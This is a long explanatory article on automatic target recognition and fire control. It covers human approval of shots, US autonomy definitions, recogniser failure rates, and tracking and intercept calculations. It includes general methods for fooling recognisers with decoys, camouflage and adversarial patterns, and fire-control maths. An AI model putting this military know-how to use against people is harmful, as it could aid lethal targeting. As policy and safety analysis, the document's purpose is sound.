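# Automated target recognition and AI-based fire control: where a person must approve the shot and where none is required

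## The steps of an attack and where a person can approve it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in data from a radar, camera or other sensor and classifies each one, for example as a tank, ship or missile. Fire control is the set of sensors, computers and controls used to aim and time a shot at such an object. Armed forces have long used machines for parts of this work. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself by radar, in combat against ships. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions.

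Most weapons still need a person's approval before they attack, but some do not. A ship's gun may fire on an incoming missile with nobody at the trigger, while the crew of an armed drone in the same war must approve each missile launch. The central question is why a force requires a person's approval at one moment of an attack and not at another.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a warship comes under attack from a missile flying low over the sea. The ship's response is an attack on a single target, and it begins with detection. The radar receives echoes from waves, birds and the missile, and its processor reports those that stand out from the background by more than a set margin. Each report is a point that gives an object's range and bearing at one instant. A lower margin lets the radar detect the missile farther away but causes more false alarms, which are reports of a target where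 there is nothing or where the object is something else. The next step, tracking, joins the points that fit a single moving object into a track, a running estimate of position and motion that the computer uses to predict where the object will be next.

Classification uses the track and other sensor data, such as speed, height, an image or a radar signature, to label an object as, for example, an anti-ship missile or a helicopter. Identification assigns the object an allegiance. The usual tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply indicates a friend, but no reply is weak evidence of an enemy because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Official texts often use "identify" to mean simply recognising a target.

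The decision to permit or refuse fire is based on the labelled track and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may fire. Weapon assignment then matches the target to a gun or launcher that can reach it in time. To fire, the computer works out where the target will be when the shell or missile arrives, points the weapon there and times the shot. A guided weapon keeps correcting its course in flight, and in the last part it often steers by its own sensor, which engineers call terminal guidance. In the final step, assessment, the crew or the computer uses new sensor data to judge whether the target is gone, and starts over if it is not.

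*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out the steps of an attack as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. NATO doctrine for targets that turn up during an operation has much the same steps. Machines took over most of them long ago. Heat-seeking missiles have guided themselves in combat since 1958, according to CNAS. The US Navy put Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, engages and assesses the kill without operator input. Machines have therefore been able to run the whole sequence for more than forty years, at least against fast objects approaching a ship where civilians are mostly absent.

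### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers call the sequence a loop and sort weapons by the person's role in it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that specific attack on that specific target. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time once the system is active. These terms have no agreed legal standing, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out, and how much control a person has depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether the operator can step in before the attack.

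Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he argues that it implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. His objection is persuasive, given how broadly the term "human in the loop" is applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses it for "fire and forget" missiles because a person picked the target, though that person may have no further part in the attack after launch. The same term covers weapons whose crew watches the target until impact.

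These systems are easier to distinguish by when a person authorises the attack. Under per-shot approval, a person looks at a particular target and authorises an attack on it. Armed, remotely piloted drones are the familiar example. Their software may track a vehicle or recommend an engagement, but the crew must release the missile. In a supervised automatic mode, an operator authorises attacks by switching the mode on, and this authorisation covers every object that meets the preset criteria until someone switches the mode off. Phalanx works this way when it fires automatically.

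Approval at launch authorises one weapon to complete the attack alone. A pilot who fires an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a chosen aircraft has in effect approved that shot. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself on the target. In its autonomous mode, it circles for up to nine hours until it picks up emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then flies into the source, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank. The person who launches a Harpy in this mode approves a search for enemy radars and may not know whether there are any in the area.

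A weapon can move between these classes. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls Phalanx directly, but the operator can activate its automatic mode when more threats arrive than a human can track and engage. The gun, radar and ammunition are the same in both modes. An inspector who examined the mounting in port could establish that it can fire without approval for each shot, but not whether it had done so.

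Horowitz uses the same example to argue that automatic fire still involves human judgment, because a commander authorised the system to protect the ship and an operator chose to switch the mode on. That is true, but the operator judges only that the ship is under attack and that anything flying at it fast from that direction is probably hostile, not whether the particular object the gun hits thirty seconds later is a threat. Whether judging the situation can substitute for judging the object depends on how likely something harmless is to meet the gun's criteria.

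### The American definitions and the word "select"

In 2012, the United States became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, and its definitions are now widely used outside the country. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if, after activation, it is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

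The first definition expressly includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can end an engagement. Phalanx in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even when a sailor is watching the console. The Congressional Research Service equates "autonomous" with "out of the loop" and puts supervised weapons in a separate category, which does not match the directive's wording.

The second definition allows a great deal of automation. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and home in on the target. The operator only has to decide which target to attack, so the distinction depends entirely on what "select" means.

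The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A specific group means a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a type of target such as one model of tank. If an officer sends a missile against the tank column crossing a particular bridge, he has selected the target and the missile is semi-autonomous. If he sends it to find any tank of a given model in a valley, the missile has to select the target and is therefore autonomous.

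CNAS describes munitions that release several guided submunitions over a group of targets a person has chosen, after which each submunition picks its own target within the group. The weapon still fits the semi-autonomous definition because a person chose the group. The directive also counts missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile with the same software could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on where and when crews fire it.

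Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves and sets out two readings. On the broad reading, selection includes both the operator's earlier choice of a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and the machine's discovery of a vehicle in that category. Selection is then never fully automatic, even in the most autonomous weapon. On the narrow reading, selection is only the discovery of the particular vehicle, which the machine does alone, but the definition then ignores what people contributed. The US text is closer to the narrow reading because it does not count the choice of a type as the choice of a target.

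Military practice gives the broad reading some support. In NATO's procedure for planned targets, which the Lieber Institute piece (also by Sari) summarises, political guidance first sets which kinds of target staffs may consider. Staffs then find candidates, test the intelligence, validate each candidate as a lawful objective and rank them. Just before the strike, the crew confirms that the object ahead is the validated target. On this view, selection is a long process of filtering by many people, and an autonomous weapon takes over the last part. That part still matters, because correctly judging that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

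On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India relays a *New York Times* investigation which concluded that operators directed the drone to the station and software then selected the specific target, believed to be the propane tanks. That conclusion is an inference about the drone's last moments, based on recovered wreckage that included an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. If it is correct, people selected the target, at least in part, under the broad reading of "select", and the machine selected it under the narrow one.

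States have argued for years over the same verbs in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on the term as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is building AI into weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the prevailing formula, "select and engage", covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades as well as anything futuristic.

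### Fixed rules and learned recognition

Neither American definition mentions artificial intelligence. Gregory Allen explains in the CSIS commentary that ordinary software is enough for a high degree of autonomy in some military tasks. Engineers can write fixed rules that classify an object as a threat if it approaches the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height, or a radar signal as a target if it matches an entry in the library. The Harpy uses this kind of matching, and many other weapons that fire by themselves also use no machine learning.

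In learned recognition, developers instead assemble examples, typically images with the right labels attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces the labels. Nobody specifies the features that identify a tank. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a recognition mode of this kind. It learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares its camera images with them. The Lieber Institute piece compares the bomb with the Harpy and finds that in both cases people define the category of target in advance and the weapon finds the instance. The machine does more of the work in the SPICE-250, because it uses learned features of appearance in place of the facts that make an object a lawful target.

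The practical difference between the two kinds of software is how they fail. An engineer can read a written rule and work out which harmless objects would satisfy it. A learned model can recognize objects that are hard to describe by rule, such as a vehicle half under trees, but its performance depends on its training examples, and CSIS warns that it can decline if the surroundings change and nobody retrains the model. Labels are a poor guide to which kind a weapon contains. The same commentary notes that Russian manufacturers routinely advertise automated systems as AI whether or not they use machine learning.

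Autonomy and AI are therefore separate properties. A Harpy is autonomous but does not need machine learning. A drone may use the most advanced recognition software available to highlight vehicles for its pilot and still leave every decision to fire to a person.

### No American rule puts a person in every loop

Neither the directive nor any other Defense Department policy requires a person to approve a weapon's shot, though many people, including some in the military, believe that US policy does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that his side lacked "the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that Pelini was "simply wrong". General Mike Murray, then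 the head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force against people two months after Pelini. The policy even expressly exempts some automatic defences of the kind Pelini's office dealt with from the extra review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass.

The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The appropriate level can differ between weapons and settings. Horowitz says that his office deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the 2023 text. He names one exception in US policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for decisions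 on the use of nuclear weapons.

The misreading persists despite the correction. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Another official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in its automatic mode, so the second statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older, rule-based software.

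The same Bloomberg report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that discusses moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. But the directive's 2023 text already left open when a person approves the shot. When an American crew has to approve every shot, the requirement comes from its rules of engagement, the way its weapon works, or a commander's doubt about what the machine can tell apart.

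## How a machine recognises a target and how it errs

In public tests, the best recognition software names the right type of vehicle more than 95% of the time when the test images resemble its training images. When the background or the viewing angle changes, the best results often fall below 40%. A commander deciding whether a weapon may fire without approval for each shot therefore needs to know where its developers tested it, not only how well it scored. The commander also needs to know how many real targets are likely to be in view, because that affects what share of the machine's reports are right.

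### From sensor data to a label

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which an aircraft or satellite combines the echoes it receives along its flight path into an image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard three-stage design of prescreening, discrimination and classification to Lincoln Laboratory in the United States, which proposed it in 1993.

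Prescreening searches a large image for spots that stand out. The software compares each pixel's brightness with the average of the pixels around it and keeps those that exceed the average by a set factor. Since the comparison is local, the threshold rises over a bright, cluttered patch and falls over smooth grass, which keeps the false-alarm rate roughly constant. Engineers call this method CFAR, for constant false-alarm rate. If one background pixel in a million passes the threshold, an image of 100 million pixels still yields about 100 false alarms.

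Discrimination isolates each candidate and removes those that are probably trees, rocks or buildings, for example because they are the wrong size. Classification then identifies the type of each remaining candidate from finer features, such as the arrangement of the points that reflect most strongly. At its most detailed, it can distinguish a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects emit, so the software looks for a contrast in temperature. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, explain that a vehicle's thermal appearance depends on engine heat, on how its materials hold warmth and on earlier conditions around it. The same truck can look quite different just after it stops and after a cold night.

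For video, many developers now use a single neural network to both find and classify objects. It takes in a complete frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. As a last step, the software discards boxes whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

### Templates, networks and unknown objects

Older recognisers match templates. Engineers build a library of reference images showing each vehicle type from many angles, and the software compares a new object with each image and reports the closest match. People can inspect the library and see what is missing from it. But a tank with its turret turned or its hatches open matches its template less well, and no library covers every combination of angle, load and damage.

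A neural network stores no reference images. It passes the picture through layers of filters, whose values come from training, and ends with one raw score for each class it knows. A common last step, called softmax, converts the raw scores into numbers that people read as probabilities. If z(i) is the raw score for class i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))].

These numbers add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. If a network trained on ten types of military vehicle receives a picture of a combine harvester, it still divides the full probability among those ten types and gives one of them the highest number.

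According to *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022), a general weakness of existing recognisers is that developers build them on the assumption that every object belongs to a class in the training set. Open-set recognition is an attempt to let the software classify an object as "none of these". The simplest version rejects any object whose highest score for any known class is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of such methods, attributes part of the difficulty to the extremely large range of unknown objects, because a rule that works on a few of them may not work on the rest.

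*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tested several of these methods on radar images of ten vehicle types. The networks were trained on seven types and had to reject the other three. Every method did worse when unknown types appeared, though networks that were better at telling known vehicles apart also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Rejecting three unfamiliar vehicle types is easier than rejecting the unknown objects on a road, which include farm machinery, wrecks and home-made trailers.

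### Misses, false alarms and the number of targets present

The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the machine reports. The false-alarm rate, in its simplest form, is the share of other objects that it reports as targets. Radar engineers often count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour instead. Precision is the share of reports that are correct.

A confusion matrix shows which mistakes the machine makes. It is a table with a row for each true type and a column for each type the machine can report, so the cell in the row "bus" and the column "troop carrier" counts buses reported as troop carriers. A single accuracy figure gives that error the same weight as mistaking one model of tank for another, even though the tank error may not matter much to the person ordering the attack and the bus error does.

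Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers plot the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate at every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Adjusting the threshold only selects a point on this curve, while better software or a better sensor can improve the whole curve.

Neither rate gives the share of reports that are right, which also depends on how common targets are. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, 10 of which are targets, and the software detects 95% of targets and wrongly reports 2% of everything else. On average it makes 9.5 true reports and, from the 990 other objects, 19.8 false ones. Only 32% of its reports are right. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same software makes 475 true reports and 10 false ones, and 98% are right. In general,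 if p is the share of objects that are targets, D the probability of detection and F the false-alarm rate,

precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F].

The table also includes a stricter threshold, at which the software detects 80% of targets and wrongly reports 0.2% of other objects as targets. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Threshold | True reports | False reports | Missed targets | Reports that are right |
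|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lower | 9.5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 10 | Stricter | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 500 | Lower | 475 | 10 | 25 | 98% |
| 500 | Stricter | 400 | 1 | 100 | 99.8% |

A machine's target reports are more reliable over an empty sea because there are few other objects to mistake for a target. If a warship's radar tracks ten incoming missiles and five other objects, the lower threshold gives on average 9.5 true reports and 0.1 false ones, so about 99% are right. A missed missile may sink the ship, which is another reason to keep the threshold low. But if no missile is in the air, every report is false, however good the software. An officer who switches on an automatic mode is therefore judging p, the share of objects in view that are hostile.

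In a town, hundreds of cars, vans and lorries may surround each military vehicle. At the lower threshold, a person approving each shot would have to reject about two reports in three, and a weapon that needed no approval would attack every reported target. The share of false reports could be even higher, because the example assumes a fixed false-alarm rate of 2% and clutter tends to raise it. A second look may not help much, since another picture of the same van under the same tree is likely to produce the same mistake.

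### Radar tests from MSTAR to ATRNet-STAR

The standard test for radar recognition is still MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images of ten military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. Usually, a network trains on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and then classifies the same vehicles seen from 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right.

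A network can get much of that score without seeing the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Researchers first reported this flaw in 2004. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) also noted weaknesses in the dataset, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributed the shortcut to the texture of the ground and its brightness relative to the vehicle. When the ground is blanked out instead, accuracy is 98.5%. A network can therefore recognise these vehicles without the ground, but its score on the full images does not show whether it has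 recognised the vehicle or the ground.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a harder dataset because more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, imaging them from all sides and at four depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down). They report 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. They trained ten networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another. The best results are given below; guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

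| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to between 30° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Terrain, from open ground to town, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0% |

Even these scores overstate what any single network can do, because a different network came first in each of the last three rows. The network that scored highest on new terrain scored only 16.4% on unfamiliar sides of the vehicle. The top figure is probably too high as well, because Liu and colleagues divided the images at random for that test. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random division puts them in both the training and the test set.

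Shaya's experiments trace part of the collapse on new terrain to the background, which helped his network on familiar ground but caused errors elsewhere. The network scored 96.8% on fresh images from the open ground where it had trained and 22.8% in the town, factory and woodland. When he blanked out everything except the vehicle in both the training and test images, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%. That recovered only eight points, so most of the loss must have other causes, such as trees and buildings that hide part of the vehicle or change its echo. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on a large collection of radar images, still relied on the background, and did so more than a network pretrained on photographs.

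He also measured how a change in depression angle affected accuracy, holding the number of training images fixed. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0% accuracy, and replacing half of those images with ones from 15 degrees reduced accuracy to 63.9%.

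The result most relevant to weapons is that filling most of the gaps in a library made the remaining vehicles harder to recognise. Shaya trained a network on 40 vehicle types, 30 of them shown from two depression angles and ten from only one, then tested it at the angle the ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network named the ten correctly in 9.0% of images and mistook them for one of the 30 in 89.5%. When all 40 types lacked the second angle, accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya suggests that the first network had learned to treat the look of that angle as a sign that the object was one of the 30.

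An operator would have little warning of this, because the same network got 69% of the complete types right at that angle. Shaya proposes that the software check how far the viewing angle is from the nearest reference image for each candidate type, and pass the object to a human analyst if the gap is large. The idea is sensible and easy to implement, but it requires an analyst with time to look. His paper is a single-author preprint that relies mainly on one network. The angle tests used 230 training images per vehicle type, and the exact percentages could shift with more data. Liu and colleagues found the same steep losses with ten networks.

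### Infrared and video

Distance can cause the same problem in infrared. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a detector on US Army thermal video of vehicles driving in circles in a desert. The training video showed four vehicle types at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over the whole range of thresholds and then over the vehicle types, and counts a detection only if the reported box sufficiently overlaps the true one. The detector scored 99.6% at the distances it had trained on but 37.7% at 3 kilometres, 500 metres beyond them.

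Results varied widely between vehicles. At 3 kilometres, the detector found 62% of the T-72 tanks, and 70% of its reports of a T-72 were right. For the BTR-70, a wheeled troop carrier, the figures were 13% and 17%. Safdar and colleagues suggest that detection of the T-72 held up better because the tank is larger and gives off more heat. They attribute the overall fall to targets covering fewer pixels and to a change in the surrounding clutter.

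Eker and colleagues set an easier task: finding vehicles of any kind in infrared images from drones. Their detector trained on three collections and scored a mean average precision of 50.8 on a fourth with a similar viewpoint. It scored 25.6 on a fifth, taken by drones flying much lower. They then used generative AI to turn ordinary colour images of the new places into artificial infrared images. Adding these to the training data raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. A force could use this method before a campaign if it already had colour images of the area.

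Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well public detectors work without military training data. Research institutes and arms companies from several European countries filmed tanks, other vehicles and people in France and Norway, in snow, in rain and behind trees. They kept the footage private, so no public model could have trained on it. Eight families of detectors had only to find each object and label it a person or a vehicle. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%. On a stricter measure, which requires a closer match between the box a detector draws and the object's labelled box, no detector passed 10% for small objects seen from the air.

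Part of that failure comes from the scoring. Some detectors scored lower because they left a tank's gun barrel out of the box they drew, although an operator would still have learned that a vehicle was there. Armies also have training images that the public lacks, so the results apply more to commercial software added to a drone than to a weapon trained on years of private data. But private data helps only with the places, angles and vehicles it covers, and performance drops with radar, infrared and video.

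### Software that is surer than it is right

A wrong label does less harm if the software marks it as doubtful. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recogniser that failed to do this. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the recogniser was trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It was then tested on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%. These are round numbers from a speech, and the article does not give the number of test images. The fall in accuracy nevertheless resembles what Shaya measured for a large change of angle.

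Simpson blamed the training data. According to the same report, such data are hard to get because few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, as a car company can with pedestrians and streetlights.

Software is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a network for sensing with millimetre-wave radio, notes that modern networks are typically overconfident and finds the same fault in its own. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a number T before the softmax step turns the scores into probabilities. If T is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together and the top one falls. This cut the calibration error by 45 to 70% across four datasets. The order of the classes stays the same, so the software makes as many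 mistakes as before but reports lower confidence when it makes them.

Engineers choose T using labelled examples from familiar conditions, but they usually have no labels for new terrain. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing methods for this situation assume too high an accuracy on the new data, and it proposes estimating the accuracy from that data itself. Until such methods have been shown to work on military images, a rule that a weapon may fire whenever its confidence exceeds 90% gives little protection in unfamiliar conditions, because a recogniser like Simpson's would meet that threshold while being wrong three times out of four.

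### Maven compared with human analysts

Hardly any accuracy figures exist for software that armed forces use. The best known are for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding possible targets in imagery and other data. According to press reports from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The analysts were therefore also wrong in roughly one case in six. Without the false-alarm rates, the types of object or the time Maven and the analysts each had, nobody can work out how many of Maven's identifications in a given area would be correct.

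No newer figure has been made public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" but gives no number. Via Satellite (2023) reported that Mark Munsell, whose directorate oversees the work, said the detection performance is classified and that his analysts and the commanders they serve expect object identification to be 100% accurate. No recogniser in the public tests comes close to that in conditions it wasn't trained on.

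### Decoys, camouflage and altered inputs

In most of these tests nobody tried to fool the software, as an enemy will, so the false-alarm rates measured put no upper limit on how often an enemy can succeed. A classifier responds to measurable features such as shape, heat or radar reflection, and a decoy has those features without being a weapon. If an enemy adds 40 decoys to the 1,000 objects in the earlier example and 30 of the decoys fool the software, the share of its reports that are correct falls from 32% to 16%.

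Camouflage, by contrast, removes features that the classifier needs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected 303 close-up pictures of military vehicles under branches, nets or special coverings for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see but hard to tell apart, because six of the seven types had a similar hull, turret, barrel and tracks, and the camouflage hid the details that distinguish them. Detectors trained only on uncovered vehicles did substantially worse on these pictures.

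Stein and colleagues then used generative AI to add camouflage to the training images. This raised the mAP by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets, but only by 4.4 for multi-spectral coverings, which the image generators reproduced poorly. Developers can therefore partly counter familiar camouflage by adding examples of it to the training data, but an opponent can respond with a covering the developers have not seen.

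Adversarial examples are inputs altered to exploit the way a network combines many small cues. A pattern on a vehicle's surface that a person may dismiss as odd paint can shift enough of those cues to change the network's answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes research in which such patterns caused detectors to miss vehicles altogether. Much of this work takes place in simulation, and dust, distance or a different sensor may weaken the effect in the field. Deception can also be much simpler. If a network has learned to associate a vehicle with the ground around it, parking the vehicle somewhere else may be enough to cause an error.

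### Recognising an object does not make it a lawful target

A correct label leaves out most of what an attacker has to know. A tank's crew may be surrendering, and a military-model lorry may be carrying food to a village. An image classifier trained to name vehicle types does not report either situation. Liezenga and colleagues note a simpler version of the problem in their own test, where the software reports only a "vehicle" and a human operator would still have to judge what threat it poses.

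Under international law, whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that may not be visible in an image, such as an object's present use and the expected civilian harm. According to The Decoder, US forces who used AI to choose thousands of targets in 2026 missed a note identifying one of them as a school, and American investigators considered those forces probably responsible for the strike on it. Software that classified the building's shape perfectly would still not have shown that it was a school.

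## Fire control and the time left for a human decision

Under plausible assumptions about radar height and interceptor speed, a warship's crew has about 42 seconds to decide whether to fire at a low-flying missile travelling at 300 metres per second, but only about 4 seconds if it travels at 850 metres per second. The rest of the available time is needed to form a track and for the interceptor to reach the missile.

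### Predicting the target's path

A rotating radar detects a target only when its beam sweeps past. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes three radars on a US aircraft carrier that measured each target's position every 5, 4 and 2 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 km in 5 seconds, and every measurement of its position contains some error. The computer therefore runs a filter, which estimates the missile's position and velocity from a series of measurements.

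The most popular is the Kalman filter. It projects the last estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, then corrects the projection by part of the difference between it and the radar's reading. For distance alone,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the square of the prediction's typical error, and R is the square of the measurement's. Suppose the filter predicts that a missile is 20.00 km away, give or take 60 metres, and the radar measures 20.10 km, give or take 30 metres. K is then 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 20.08 km. The estimate is closer to the radar's figure because the radar is more precise than the prediction.

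A high K lets the estimate follow a turning missile quickly but makes it jump with each measurement error, while a low K gives a smooth path that lags behind a turn. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which Thomas and colleagues describe, runs two models side by side, one for targets that fly almost straight and one for targets that turn hard. Its engineers also tuned the filter to respond slowly for scheduling shots, so that weapons do not keep switching between targets, and quickly for pointing a radar beam.

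A filter that assumes constant velocity can predict that a weaving missile is flying away when it has already turned back towards the ship. The SSDS engineers added a test that fits a curve through recent measurements to detect such turns. An officer who approves each shot depends on this software as much as an automatic mode does, because the officer usually cannot see the missile, only the computer's estimate of it on the console.

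### Computing the intercept point

The aiming point depends on the target's position r relative to the ship, its velocity v and the interceptor's average speed s. Target and interceptor meet after a time t for which

|r + vt| = st.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its smallest positive solution is the earliest time the interceptor can meet the missile. If the missile flies straight at the ship from a distance R, that time is R divided by the sum of the two speeds. A 900 m/s interceptor fired at a 300 m/s missile 20 km away meets it after 16.7 seconds, 15 km from the ship.

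Shells slow down in flight and missiles accelerate after launch, so a fire-control computer cannot assume a fixed speed. It starts with an estimated flight time, predicts where the target will be by then, looks up how long a shot takes to reach that point, and repeats the calculation until the two times agree. It also corrects for wind and the firing ship's motion.

An error of 10 metres per second in the target's estimated velocity grows to 167 metres over that 16.7-second flight. An unguided shell would miss, which is one reason guns open fire late. A guided missile can correct its course, but only once it has data to steer by. Thomas and colleagues describe a heat-seeking interceptor that could not sense its target between launch and the moment its seeker began to search. The ship's computer had to predict the target's position and estimate the likely size of the error, which determined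 how wide an area the seeker searched.

### Ranking threats and assigning weapons

The simplest way to rank threats is by the time each needs to reach the ship. An aircraft 40 km away that closes at 250 metres per second needs 160 seconds. A missile 15 km away at 300 metres per second needs 50 seconds, so it ranks first. The computer may also consider how much damage each could do. Kochanski and Bredland (2001) report that the first version of SSDS already decided by itself which tracks were threats and scheduled weapons against them.

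A ranking does not settle how many interceptors each threat should get. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its simplest textbook form, the computer looks for the assignment that minimises

expected surviving value = V(1) × M(1) + V(2) × M(2) + … + V(n) × M(n).

V(i) is the damage that threat i would do if it got through, and M(i) is the probability that every shot at it misses. If the crew fires x interceptors at threat i, each with probability p of destroying it, then M(i) = (1 − p)^x. With several kinds of weapon, M(i) is the product of one such term for each kind. The crew cannot fire more interceptors in total than it has available.

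Suppose two missiles approach, one with a value of 10 and the other of 6, and the ship has three interceptors that each hit 70% of the time. Firing two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. Reversing the split leaves 3.54, and firing all three at the first leaves 6.27. The formula assumes that shots fail independently. If the same patch of clutter confuses both interceptors, the second reduces the surviving value by less than calculated here.

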